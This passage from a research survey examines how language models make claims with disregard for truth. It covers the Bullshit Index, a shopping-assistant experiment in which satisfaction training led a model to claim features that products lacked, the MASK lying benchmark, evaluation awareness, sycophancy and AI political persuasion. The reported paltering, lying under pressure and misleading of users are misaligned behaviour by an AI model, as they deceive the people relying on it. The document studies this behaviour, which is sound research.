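Here r is the point-biserial correlation, which is the ordinary correlation coefficient when one of the two quantities has only two values. The estimates are probabilities between 0 and 1, and each claim is either "true" or "false". The average estimate is μ₁ for statements the model claims are true and μ₀ for those it claims are false. The standard deviation of all the estimates is σ, and q is the share of statements the model claims are true.

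Suppose a model gives four statements probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2. Then σ is about 0.304. The table shows the index for four ways of making claims about these statements.

| Claims, in the same order | μ₁ | μ₀ | r | BI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, true, false, false | 0.85 | 0.25 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| True, false, false, true | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0 | 1 |
| False, false, true, true | 0.25 | 0.85 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
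| True, true, true, true | 0.55 | None | Undefined | Undefined |

A model that claims only what it finds likely scores 0.01, and so does a consistent liar that reverses every claim. This fits Frankfurt's view that liars, unlike bullshitters, pay attention to the truth. Liang and colleagues distinguish the sincere model from the liar by the sign of r, which is positive for the sincere model and negative for the liar. The index also ignores whether the model's estimates are correct. If a model gives a high probability to a wrong birthday and then states that birthday, it has made an honest mistake, and its score stays low.

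The score is undefined for a model that says "true" every time, because there are no "false" claims to average. This leaves out one of the clearest examples of bullshit, a seller who says "Yes" about every phone. The formula also has no value for an honest "I don't know."

The index can also be high when the model isn't indifferent to the truth. Suppose a model's estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and it claims "true" whenever the estimate is above 0.5. Its claims depend entirely on its estimates, but it scores 0.13 because a yes-or-no claim can't match a graded probability. If the same model claims "true" whenever the estimate is above 0.1, it scores 0.48. That model is reckless, but it still rejects anything it finds very unlikely, which an indifferent speaker would have no reason to do. A change in the index is therefore hard to interpret without looking at the claims.

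### A shopping assistant trained to please

Liang and colleagues tested a shopping assistant on Marketplace, a set of 1,200 scenarios. In each one, the assistant has a list of eight features for three products, while the user sees only the prices. The researchers focused on the cheapest product because the user would be most pleased to find the desired feature at the lowest price.

When a feature was unspecified, Llama-3-8b claimed it was present in 20.9% of replies before RLHF for user satisfaction and 84.5% afterwards, while the share of replies expressing uncertainty fell from 62.3% to 9.7%. When the feature was absent, the share claiming it rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The older Llama-2-7b changed similarly, with claims rising from 22.3% to 79.1% for unspecified features and from 18.8% to 70.9% for absent ones.

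In one scenario, a user wants the cheapest vacuum cleaner with a HEPA filter, which traps fine dust. Two of the products have one, at $363 and $302. The third costs $268, but the information about it doesn't say whether it has a HEPA filter. Before the training, Llama-3-8b named the two suitable products and recommended the one at $302. After the training, it recommended the $268 product as the cheapest that "may meet your requirement". It also called that product a popular choice among customers, though nothing in the information about it supported this.

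Unsupported claims rose slightly more when the feature was unspecified (by 63.6 points) than when it was absent (by 56.1 points). Frankfurt thought bullshit was unavoidable when people have to talk without knowing what they are talking about, and an assistant given a blank entry is in that position. But the increase for absent features was nearly as large, so missing information can't fully explain the results.

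Liang and colleagues tested whether RLHF had damaged the model's estimates or its willingness to report them. They asked the model directly whether the product had the feature, with "yes" and "no" as the only options, and recorded the probability it gave each answer. After RLHF, the model claimed features much more often, even when it gave them a low probability. They conclude that RLHF had left the model "uncommitted to reporting" the truth more than confused about it. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285 (95% confidence interval 0.216 to 0.355).

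A second measure compares the model's claims with the information it received instead of with its own estimates. The association between claims and information fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one. This result is more convincing because the researchers controlled that information and didn't have to infer it from the model's answers.

### Misleading answers and their cost

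After the training, users gave more than 80% of replies the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. But all four forms of misleading text that Liang and colleagues looked for became more common on the Marketplace questions. Paltering, the use of true statements to create a false impression, increased by 57.8%, unverified claims by 55.6%, empty rhetoric by 39.8% and weasel words by 26.8%. The increases on two other sets of questions were much smaller, between about 4% and 10%.

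To estimate the harm, the team recorded how well each shopping decision served the user and fitted a linear regression:

Y = β₀ + β_E·E + β_W·W + β_P·P + β_U·U + ε

Y is the benefit to the user, and ε is the part of Y that the other terms don't explain. The variables E, W, P and U equal 1 if the answer contained empty rhetoric (E), weasel words (W), paltering (P) or an unverified claim (U), and 0 if it didn't. Each coefficient therefore estimates how much the benefit changes when one form is present and the other three stay the same.

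| Form of text | Coefficient before RLHF | Coefficient after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Paltering | −0.49 | −0.89 |
| Unverified claim | −0.58 | −0.53 |
| Weasel words | −0.15 | 0.04 |
| Empty rhetoric | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The loss associated with paltering nearly doubled, while the loss associated with unverified claims hardly changed. This may be because a user can question an unverified claim but has little reason to question a true statement. Neither coefficient for empty rhetoric differs reliably from zero. The regression can't prove that paltering caused the bad decisions. Some scenarios may have offered no good cheap product, which could have caused both more paltering and worse purchases.

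Liang and colleagues also built BullshitEval, a set of 2,400 scenarios covering 100 assistant roles, each with four versions of the background information and six kinds of question. In one scenario, GPT-4o-mini plays a salesperson with a red car that has engine misfires and has been in minor accidents. The model mentions both problems, but adds that the misfires "may be an easy fix for someone handy with cars". In many of these scenarios the model has something to sell, so they are better evidence of how a model behaves when told to persuade than when simply asked for a fact.

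Telling models to reason step by step before answering did not make them more truthful. GPT-4o-mini's empty rhetoric increased by 20.9% and its paltering by 11.5%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet made 16.4% more unverified claims, but Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70b made fewer. Most models used fewer weasel words. These were mostly general-purpose models from 2024, so the result may not apply to models trained to reason.

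A conflict of interest had a more consistent effect. When the prompt asked the assistant to serve both the user and an institution with commercial interests, all four forms of misleading text tended to increase. Unverified claims rose by 26.1% for GPT-4o-mini and 26.7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A company could create this conflict in an ordinary customer-service prompt without telling the model to deceive anyone.

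The team then computed the Bullshit Index on BullshitEval for GPT-4o-mini, which scored 0.952, and GPT-4o, which scored 0.987. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a conflict of interest changed the scores significantly. The correlations printed beside the scores appear to be ten times too large, −0.48 instead of −0.048 in one case. The index is poorly suited to this test, which used only scenarios with a real drawback, such as a fund's high risk, and measured whether the model disclosed it. A well-informed model would give all these drawbacks a high probability. If the estimates hardly vary, they can't explain differences in disclosure, and the index can come out near 1 even for a model that is not indifferent to the truth.

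### How far to trust the labels

The language model o3-mini labeled which answers contained each form of misleading text. To check its labels, Liang and colleagues asked 1,200 people to label a sample of 30 scenarios, with ten people per scenario for each form. They measured agreement among the raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.18 for empty rhetoric and for unverified claims, 0.11 for paltering and 0.03 for weasel words.

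The o3-mini judge matched the raters' majority verdict in 70% to 90% of cases, and in every case where at least 80% of the raters agreed. In a follow-up study, participants who had read the judge's reasoning agreed with its verdict about 90% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that reading the reasoning probably influenced the participants.

The results for weasel words are especially doubtful. The judge's instructions list "some", "many", "might" and "could" as typical signs, but a chatbot given a blank data sheet should say that the phone might support 5G. The same problem affects the team's finding that weasel words dominate political answers. GPT-4o-mini used them in 91% of replies to one group of questions about conspiracy theories, and some of that vagueness may have been ordinary caution.

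Disagreement over labels matters less for the main Marketplace result, because deciding whether a reply claims that a vacuum cleaner has a HEPA filter is much easier than deciding whether it palters. But the result comes from two small, old models and a reward for immediate satisfaction, whereas developers of commercial chatbots also reward accuracy. It shows that RLHF can detach a model's claims from its information, but not how much ordinary RLHF does so. The researchers also say that their estimates are rough, because the probability of a one-word or one-digit answer may not capture all of a model's uncertainty. When "yes" and "no" are the only options, a model with no information about the answer still has to favour one or split its probability between them.

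### Honesty under pressure

A model can score well on a test of facts and still say things that contradict its own estimate of the truth. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) measures honesty and accuracy separately with 1,500 examples. Each concerns a checkable fact, such as whether the US poverty rate was above 5% in 2020 (it was 11.4%).

The researchers first ask the model about the fact three times, neutrally. For yes-or-no facts, they add two related questions. They treat consistent answers as the model's belief. Separately, they give the model a reason to say something else, for instance by asking for a press statement in which the truth would be unwelcome. A judge model extracts the claim from the reply, and the researchers count a lie if the claim differs from the belief. Accuracy depends only on whether the belief is correct. In a sample of 150 examples, this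 automated procedure agreed with human labels 86.4% of the time.

Of the ten models Ren and colleagues highlight, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). The researchers attribute the differences between models largely to design choices and later training.

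Some newer models do much better. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *MASK*, which uses 500 unpublished examples, honesty scores (the share of examples in which the model didn't lie) range from about 42% to 96%. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 95.3% when allowed to reason first, compared with 60.1% for a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. Reasoning raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 72.3% to 82.1%, but o3-mini stayed between 47% and 50% at all three reasoning settings.

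Progress since then has been uneven. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the April 2026 system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model scored 95.4%, compared with 90.3% for the earlier Opus 4.6 and 89.1% for the earlier Sonnet 4.6. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of one person's project, reports that most of seven newer models follow the old trend and two are clearly more honest than the trend predicts.

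A high MASK score doesn't rule out bullshit, because the benchmark counts a reply as honest if the model evades the question or has no consistent belief. Scale Labs puts such cases at roughly 25% to 35% across models. A model with no stable view of anything could therefore score 100%. The benchmark also penalizes only false claims, so a financial adviser who truthfully praises a risky fund's past returns would pass.

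A low score is also ambiguous, because between 15% and 25% of the prompts in most categories, and about half of those about disinformation, directly ask for a position that contradicts the model's belief. A model that complies is following an instruction and may not intend to deceive anyone. The researchers chose examples in which the text could plausibly mislead someone, but they didn't test for intent.

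Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations seemed to largely distinguish evaluations from real use, but that the effects on its behaviour had so far been modest.

### Models told to lie or to bullshit

Researchers can study bullshit by prompting models to produce it, rather than by looking for it in ordinary answers. In *Reasoning-Token Spikes Under Prompted Untruthful Responses in Large Language Models*, Morales, Dominik and colleagues (2026) told three reasoning models to play a truth-teller, a liar or a bullshitter, described as someone who speaks "without regard for whether it is actually true or false". Each model answered 210 multiple-choice questions many times in each role. The researchers counted reasoning tokens, the pieces of text a model writes while working towards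 its answer.

Truth-telling took the least reasoning in all three models. The researchers had expected bullshitting to take the least, because a bullshitter can ignore the truth, and lying to take the most, because a liar has to identify the truth and then avoid it.

| Model | Reasoning tokens as truth-teller, compared with liar | Compared with bullshitter | Correct answers as bullshitter |
|---|---|---|---|
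| Gemma-4-e4b | 10.3% fewer | 9.4% fewer | 11.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.9% fewer | 51.8% fewer | 76.1% |
| Qwen-3.5-9b | 68.0% fewer | 75.3% fewer | 41.2% |

The last column helps explain why the prediction failed. Each question had four options, so a model choosing without regard for truth should be right about 25% of the time. Gemma was right far less often, which suggests that it usually identified the correct answer and avoided it, as a liar would. GPT-OSS mostly gave the correct answer, so neither model behaved as if the truth made no difference.

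The models also spent tokens working out their role. Qwen wrote at one point, "do I answer correctly? Or do I just say something?" The prompt told every model to think carefully before answering, which, as Morales and colleagues acknowledge, conflicts with an instruction to disregard the truth. So the experiment shows that these models use more reasoning when they play an untruthful character, but it doesn't measure how much they would use if they were really indifferent to the truth. A shopping assistant that has learned to say "Yes" may need no extra reasoning, because it is answering as it usually does.

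The study found differences in reasoning length only between averages over many answers, and only in models that had been told to be untruthful. If the pattern also held for single answers, outsiders could use length to check for signs of lying when a company hides a model's reasoning but reports how long it is, as some do.

### Reading the estimate inside the model

The Bullshit Index and MASK both infer what a model represents as true from its answers to questions. If training has made the model's answers unreliable, these answers may be unreliable too. Researchers can try to avoid this problem by reading the estimate from the model's internal activity, where Marks and Tegmark found a pattern that tracked whether statements were true.

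Each layer of a model represents a statement as a list of numbers, 4,096 in Llama-3.1-8B. Researchers train a simple classifier, called a probe, that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. A high total means "true" and a low total means "false". The set of weights is called a truth direction. If one direction worked for every kind of statement, a researcher could detect a mismatch by comparing the probe's result with the model's claim, without asking the model anything.

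Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found that no single direction reliably separates true statements from false ones in the four small models they tested. They trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and measured how often a probe ranked a true statement above a false one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In some early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a probe scored almost 1 on these statements but almost 0 on negative ones, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", because it had picked up something related to the wording instead of truth. This problem disappeared in the middle layers.

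Probes could fail on harder statements even in later layers. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a given country scored only 0.57 on similar claims about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims scored 0.82, so the model contained usable information about them, but in a different direction from the one the first probe had learned. Probes for arithmetic also got worse when the sums needed more steps. For simple facts, the direction also changed almost completely when the researchers asked the model whether a statement was correct instead of just showing it the statement.

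This limits what a mismatch can prove. Suppose a chatbot says that one phone contract is cheapest over two years, which takes several calculations to work out, and a probe trained on simple facts classifies the claim as false. The chatbot may have contradicted its own estimate, or the probe may have measured that estimate incorrectly. Poulis and colleagues tested models of only about 2 to 9 billion parameters and looked for a linear pattern at the end of each statement. Larger models may contain a more general signal, and a different method might find one.

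### Correct answers abandoned under pressure

All these tests assume that a model has a fairly stable estimate to compare with its claims. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) took 995 questions that Qwen3-30B had answered correctly 30 times out of 30 and added misleading context. Accuracy fell to 33.8%. For example, the model always named Marcelo Viana as the Brazilian who was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012, until it saw several other agents agree on Jacob Palis.

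A model that gives way to a unanimous group may have learned that a consensus is usually right, so giving way isn't necessarily indifference to truth. People also sensibly change their minds when several others disagree with them. Ren and colleagues kept prompts that claim to offer new evidence out of MASK because such prompts may change the model's belief as well as its statement. But some of Xu's contexts contained only true statements about the wrong answer, such as facts about Leibniz for a question whose answer is Newton. These give the model no reason to change its answer, so a change looks more like distraction than deference or indifference.

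Xu and colleagues found that a model's answers were more stable when it could also answer related questions correctly. They scored each question by multiplying the model's accuracy on it by the geometric mean of its accuracies on the related questions, then compared the top and bottom 35% of questions by this score. The model had originally answered all of these questions correctly every time, but under pressure from other agents, Qwen3's accuracy fell by 17.6 points on the top group and 28.8 points on the bottom group.

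Models show similar weaknesses in longer conversations. University of Arizona News' *Study* (2026) describes a test of seven older models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in conversations with repeated false statements. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to endorse the misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least, and all seven did worse on obscure topics. Some models alternated between accepting and rejecting the same false statement. In Stuff (2026), one of the researchers described separate tests on films and novels, in which Claude again resisted falsehoods best, followed by Grok and ChatGPT, with Gemini and DeepSeek further behind.

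A model that changes its answer with the user's mood can't be sincere both times unless its estimate changes too. To check whether it does, researchers would have to measure the estimate again during the conversation, for example by asking a neutral question that doesn't affect the model's reply to the user. If the estimate stayed the same while the answers changed, the model would be sycophantic and, at least on that question, indifferent to truth.

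### Telling indifference from error and lying

Changing a model's information changes its claims if it was mistaken, but not if it is indifferent to the truth. MASK doesn't allow this comparison, because its prompts push the model only towards a falsehood. A model that chooses to deceive would fail in the same way as one that says whatever the situation rewards. One would also need prompts that reward the truth, to see whether the model asserts it because of the reward.

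Marketplace includes two versions of the same 1,200 scenarios, one with the feature present and one with it absent. After RLHF, Llama-3-8b claimed the feature in 97.8% of scenarios when it was present and 67.9% when it was absent. These shares add up to 165.7%, so the model must have claimed the feature in both versions of at least 65.7% of the scenarios, whatever its information showed. Before RLHF, it could have done so in at most 11.8%.

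Ordinary error can't explain this, because the assistant had the correct information. When the product lacked the feature, the claim contradicted that information, as a lie would. The assistant would also usually have made the same claim if the product had had the feature, so by Stokke and Fallis's test it resembles a seller who lies and bullshits at once. In this sense the assistant was only partly indifferent, because a gap of 30 points remained between present and absent features.

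The false birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave for Adam Kalai are harder to classify. Because the dates differed, MASK's procedure would find no consistent belief and therefore no lie. The Bullshit Index would need examples of dates the model rejected as well as dates it asserted. A better test would ask for many birthdays, some well documented and some absent from the training text, and tell the model each time to answer only if it knows. If the model gave a date equally often in both cases, having the information wouldn't affect whether it answered. If it usually declined when the date was absent, the three false dates for Kalai would look more like lapses in a model whose answers otherwise depend on the information it has.

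## How readers respond to people who disregard the truth

Telling indifference to the truth from error requires many answers and some access to the model, but a reader usually has only one answer and no access. Since about 2015, psychologists have studied how people respond to bullshit from other people, and their results help in interpreting experiments on language models. Much of this research relies on a theory of persuasion from the 1980s.

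### Weighing arguments and relying on surface cues

*The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion* (Petty and Cacioppo, 1986) distinguishes two routes by which a message can change someone's attitude. On the central route, people think about the arguments and change their minds if the arguments seem good. On the peripheral route, they rely on a cue that takes little thought, such as an expert source or many arguments. People are more likely to weigh the arguments if the subject matters to them and they know something about it. The theory predicts that attitudes formed on the central route last longer and resist counterarguments better.

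*Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion* (Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman, 1981) describes a classic test in which 145 students heard a recording in favour of a compulsory exam for final-year students. Some students believed the exam might start the next year, and others that it might start in ten years, after they had left. The recording gave either eight strong arguments, which relied on statistics and data, or eight weak ones, which relied more on opinions and examples. The researchers attributed it either to a commission chaired by a Princeton professor or to a high-school class. The quality of the arguments had more effect on students who might have to take the exam. The expert source significantly increased agreement only among students who would have left before the exam started.

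The theory therefore predicts that readers who aren't weighing the arguments will respond to how fluent and confident a text looks, whether or not it is true. Length alone can persuade them. Wood, Kallgren and Priesler (1985), in *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion*, cite an experiment in which such people agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. Readers who do weigh the arguments should recognise empty rhetoric, but they may still accept a made-up fact. The "strong" arguments in the exam study were ones that had prompted mostly favourable thoughts in a pretest, and an invented statistic could do the same if readers had no way to check it.

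Psychologists disagree about whether there are two routes to persuasion. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) note that both leading theories of the time had two, but argue for a single process in which people treat both arguments and cues as evidence. The prediction about invented statistics would be the same on either view.

### Bullshit compared with evidence

The psychologist John Petrocelli used this theory in *Bullshitting and persuasion* (*British Journal of Social Psychology*, 2021). In the first of two experiments, he gave participants strong or weak arguments and framed them either as based on evidence or as bullshit, meaning communication with little or no regard for truth or evidence. The bullshit frame made weak arguments more persuasive and strong arguments less persuasive. In the second experiment, he also varied how attractive the source was. The results suggested that the bullshit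 frame led people to rely more on surface cues, while the evidence frame led them to weigh the arguments.

This would explain why the effect of the frame depended on the arguments. People who stop weighing arguments are less likely to notice when one is weak, but they give strong ones less credit. So the experiments don't show that bullshit is generally more persuasive than evidence. They also had no lying condition, so they can't test Frankfurt's claim that bullshit is a greater enemy of the truth than lying.

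### Liars and bullshitters over time

*Lies and bullshit* (Petrocelli, Seta and Seta, 2023) compared how people respond to liars and to bullshitters. Participants read an advertisement for a fictitious gluten-free pizza, and some then learned that the advertiser was a known liar or a known bullshitter. The researchers measured attitudes to the pizza immediately and again 14 days later to test for a sleeper effect, in which a message becomes more persuasive over time because people remember it but forget the reason to distrust it.

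The effect appeared whether the advertiser was labelled a bullshitter or a liar. At both times, though, people who had learned that he was a bullshitter liked the pizza more than those who had learned that he was a liar. After 14 days, the bullshitter group's attitudes no longer differed significantly from those of a control group that had received no warning, although the warning may still have had a small effect. Petrocelli and colleagues found no sign that the two warnings faded at different rates, so the bullshitter label seems to have been a weaker warning from the start.

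*New psychology research reveals the insidious nature of bullshit* (Dolan, 2026) describes three later studies of belief in factual statements, by Petrocelli, Elijah Rice and Joseph Curran. In the first, 204 students rated 42 statements, half of them false, after learning that the statements came from an average person, a known liar or a known bullshitter. They rated the average person's statements highest, the bullshitter's next and the liar's lowest. This ranking is reasonable, because hearing a claim from a known liar is evidence against it, while a bullshitter's claim may well be true.

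Readers' responses in the second experiment are harder to explain as good reasoning. The experiment used the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to believe a statement more if they have seen it before. First, 293 students rated how interesting 66 statements were, some of which appeared twice. They then rated the truth of 88 statements, old and new. One group learned that the author had been told to include some obvious lies, and another that the author had been told to include statements without regard for truth. Half of the students learned this before reading any statements, and the rest learned it between the two rating tasks.

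An early warning reduced the illusory truth effect in every group. A late warning reduced it for lies but not for bullshit, and students who learned afterwards that the author had disregarded the truth showed the strongest illusory truth effect in the experiment. If this carries over to chatbots, telling people after they have read a chatbot's answers that the text was produced without regard for truth may do little to correct their beliefs.

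The earlier results might have arisen because students assumed that a bullshitter says fewer false things than a liar. To control for this, the researchers told 318 students in the third experiment that exactly half of the statements were lies, bullshit or false, depending on the group. They found the same pattern. Some of the bullshit half could still be true, whereas students would expect the lies to be false. But this difference would affect new and repeated statements alike, so it doesn't explain why repetition had more effect in the bullshit group.

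These results support part of Frankfurt's argument. He suggested that people tolerate bullshit more than lies, and the experiments indicate that they also guard against it less. But the statements were neutral trivia, and nobody in the experiments bullshitted. Petrocelli told Dolan that, strictly speaking, the findings concern the effects of a label and the expectations that come with it.

### Sentences that only sound profound

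Other researchers have varied the text instead of the label. *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) used sentences from two websites that combine impressive words at random. One example is "Imagination is inside exponential space time events". The sentences are grammatical but have no clear meaning, so they fit Cohen's definition of bullshit. Programs also generated them without regard for truth, so these studies are an early test of how people respond to machine-made text.

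In the first study, 279 Canadian students rated ten meaningless sentences from 1 (not at all profound) to 5 (very profound). The average rating was 2.6, and 27% of the students gave an average rating above 3. In a later study, American adults gave the meaningless sentences an average of 2.29 and ordinary motivational quotations, such as "A wet person does not fear the rain", an average of 3.13. People could tell the two apart to some extent, but many still found some depth in the meaningless sentences.

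Students with higher vocabulary scores gave the meaningless sentences lower ratings (a correlation of −0.37), as did students who were better at solving problems with a tempting wrong answer (−0.33). In the first study, higher ratings were correlated with religious belief (0.27). In the fourth, they were correlated with belief in the paranormal (0.30) and in conspiracy theories (0.17). These correlations are modest and don't show that receptivity to bullshit causes the beliefs.

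High ratings for the meaningless sentences could mean that people fail to detect bullshit or that they find nearly everything profound. To separate these explanations, Pennycook and colleagues subtracted each person's average rating for the meaningless sentences from their average for the quotations. People who reasoned more analytically tended to show a larger gap in the third study (a correlation of 0.23), but the correlation in the fourth was only 0.10 and not significant. A general tendency to give high ratings clearly plays some part, since 22 of the 114 people in the third study gave unusually high ratings even to statements like "Newborn babies require constant attention".

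Later studies have mostly found similar results. Pfattheicher and Schindler (2016), in *Misperceiving Bullshit as Profound Is Associated with Favorable Views of Cruz, Rubio*, used the same ten sentences and got an average of 2.66. Sepúlveda‐Páez, Leiva‐Bianchi and colleagues, in *Relationship Between Bullshit, Cognitive Skills, and Belief Systems*, combined 46 experiments and confirmed the links with reasoning, vocabulary and paranormal and conspiracy beliefs. Dolan (2025), in *People with lower cognitive ability more likely to fall for pseudo-profound bullshit*, reports that most of the data came from Canada and the United States. It is less clear why some people are more receptive. Bainbridge, Quinlan and colleagues (2019), in *Openness/Intellect and Susceptibility to Pseudo-Profound Bullshit*, found in their first study that people who tend to see patterns where there are none were worse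 at telling meaningless sentences from meaningful ones, but their second study was less conclusive.

Calling a sentence profound is also different from believing it. Participants were told to think about what each sentence might mean, so they may have assumed that it meant something. These sentences also resemble only one kind of chatbot text, empty rhetoric. A chatbot can also state a false birthday, which a reader can believe without finding it profound.

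### How a producer's indifference could change beliefs

A reader sees the text but not the producer's attitude toward the truth. If the reader knows nothing about the producer, the same text has the same effect whatever that attitude is, just as a "Yes" from any of the phone sellers had the same effect on a buyer who knew nothing about them. A producer's indifference to the truth can therefore affect what readers believe only by changing the text or by changing what they believe about its source.

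A writer who doesn't care about the truth can leave out awkward facts and hedges, and add precise details without checking them. This may make the text more persuasive, but it may also introduce mistakes that knowledgeable readers notice. Style could also matter. *Dazzled and Confused*, a thesis on bullshitting as a strategy, found that the best predictor of receptivity to bullshit was how beautiful people judged it to be.

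Beliefs about a source can affect how credible readers find a text even when the text has no clear meaning. In *The Einstein effect*, Hoogeveen, Haaf and colleagues showed 10,195 people in 24 countries meaningless statements attributed at random to a scientist or a spiritual guru. People rated the statements attributed to the scientist 0.70 points more credible on a 7-point scale. Petrocelli's labels also work through beliefs about the source, but they describe a situation that few chatbot users are in. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a knowledgeable assistant may treat it more like the scientist than like the bullshitter.

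The text can also change what people believe about its source. In the exam study, students who heard the strong arguments rated the speaker's qualifications at 7.6 out of 11, compared with 4.9 for the weak arguments. Ratings for the commission and the high-school class differed by much less, 6.8 against 5.7. Inventing good statistics may therefore make a chatbot seem more expert.

### An experiment that would isolate indifference

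To measure the effect of indifference to truth, researchers would have to vary how much writers care about truth and keep everything else the same. They could ask two groups of writers to answer the same questions from the same notes, at the same length, and pay both groups for answers that readers like. One group would also earn a large bonus for accuracy. Both groups would be paid to please readers because otherwise they would differ in their aims as well as in their concern for truth.

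The researchers would then assign readers at random to one group's answers or to an unrelated text, and measure the readers' beliefs before and after. They would need many answers from each group, since any two texts differ in other ways. The pleasing answer should be true for some questions and false for others, because an indifferent writer will sometimes be right. The researchers should not match the texts on hedging or on the number of claims, since indifference may affect readers through those differences.

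Telling half of the readers how the writers were paid would separate the effect of the text from the effect of knowing about its source. Suppose that, among readers who aren't told, belief in a false claim rises by 3 points after they read the careful writers' answers and by 8 points after they read the indifferent writers' answers. The 5-point difference is due to the text. If the indifferent writers' answers raise belief by only 6 points among readers who are told, knowing about the payment reduces the effect by 2 points.

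Researchers could train two copies of a language model to please users and reward only one of them for accuracy as well. Telling a model to bullshit is less reliable. When Morales and colleagues did this, one model gave the correct answer much less often than chance, as a liar would. Liang and colleagues compared a model before and after RLHF, which is closer to the two-copy design, but that training gave the model a new aim as well as weakening the link between its claims and its information.

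### What experiments on models use instead

The main experiments on how model-written text changes beliefs each use one of three stand-ins for bullshit instead of varying concern for truth in this way.

| The model's task | Closest human case | How it differs from bullshit |
|---|---|---|
| Persuade the reader | An advertiser | The model may still care about accuracy, and any effect may come from its effort to persuade |
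| Mislead the reader | A liar | The model has to take account of the truth in order to avoid it |
| Answer or help, with no side to argue | A seller answering a question | The model may be accurate, honestly mistaken or indifferent |

The political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues studied belong in the first row, as do the conversations in which a model argued against conspiracy theories. A model that tries to persuade without regard for truth is close to Frankfurt's advertiser. But developers have also trained these models to be accurate, so a model instructed to persuade isn't necessarily indifferent to the truth.

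When Costello and colleagues had a model argue for a conspiracy theory, the task was closer to lying (the second row), at least where the model internally represented the theory as false. Such an experiment can show how much harm a deliberate deceiver could do with a model. It is less informative about a shopping assistant that would have said "Yes" whatever the data sheet showed.

The false birthdays and the phone shop's "Yes" belong in the third row. The effect on belief could be smaller here, because the text isn't written to persuade and may be only a short answer. It could also be larger, because the user asked for the information, often has no opinion yet and has little reason to suspect a sales pitch.

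## Number of claims, accuracy and persuasion in political conversations

Instructing a chatbot to persuade someone of a political position favors persuasive claims but doesn't require them to be true. Several large experiments have given chatbots this instruction, then checked their claims and measured how much readers' views changed.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) reports three of these experiments. British adults rated their agreement with one of 707 political positions before and after discussing it with one of 19 models. The paper reports 76,977 participants, and the Oxford Internet Institute's *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions* (2025) gives nearly the same figure. An online summary, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*,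 gives only 42,357, so many people may have taken part more than once.

### Prompts that ask for facts

The researchers gave each model one of eight instructions, chosen at random. The basic instruction was only to "be as persuasive as possible". Most of the others described a campaigning technique, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or drawing out the listener's views before arguing. One was to present a lot of high-quality facts and evidence.

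Conversations with the basic prompt had a persuasive effect of 8.3 points, and those with the fact-heavy prompt 10.6 points, about 27% more. No other technique gave as large an increase, according to *How do AI models persuade?* by the UK AI Security Institute, which helped to run the study. Tailoring the arguments to what the model knew about the reader added less than one point.

The fact-heavy prompt also produced the most claims on average, and prompts that produced more claims were generally more persuasive. The team then estimated the average number of claims for every combination of model, prompt and training. This average explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect between combinations, and 75% among the models that commercial developers had trained for release.

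These percentages are differences between averages, so they don't explain why one reader changed their mind and another didn't. Random assignment rules out the possibility that some prompts happened to get more persuadable readers. But it can't show that the number of claims caused the persuasion, because asking for facts may also change a chatbot's tone, message length and choice of arguments.

### The cost in accuracy

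An automated checker rated 81% of the claims accurate, so the models didn't persuade people mainly with falsehoods. But accuracy fell in several of the conditions where persuasion rose. The table shows the share of claims rated accurate.

| Model | Other prompts | Fact-heavy prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-4.5, second experiment | 70% | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, third experiment | 82% | 72% |

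The models made inaccurate claims even though the prompt asked for high-quality facts. Newer models weren't always more accurate. The share of claims that were inaccurate was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5 than for GPT-4.5, which was released more than two years later.

Training for persuasion reduced accuracy less. The team trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations to predict which replies would persuade people. At each turn, the chatbot drafted 12 or 20 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Among the open models in the second experiment, this raised the persuasive effect by 2.3 points and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Training the same models to imitate especially persuasive conversations made them 4.9 points more accurate but not detectably more persuasive.

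The reward model resembles the training for user satisfaction that Liang and colleagues studied, since both reward an effect on the reader regardless of truth. The damage was much greater in Liang's shopping experiment. One likely reason is that Liang's team changed the chatbot itself, while the reward model was only used to choose among replies the chatbot would have written anyway.

Accuracy fell most between two of OpenAI's releases of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower. OpenAI may have changed many things between the two versions, so this comparison can't show that one result caused the other.

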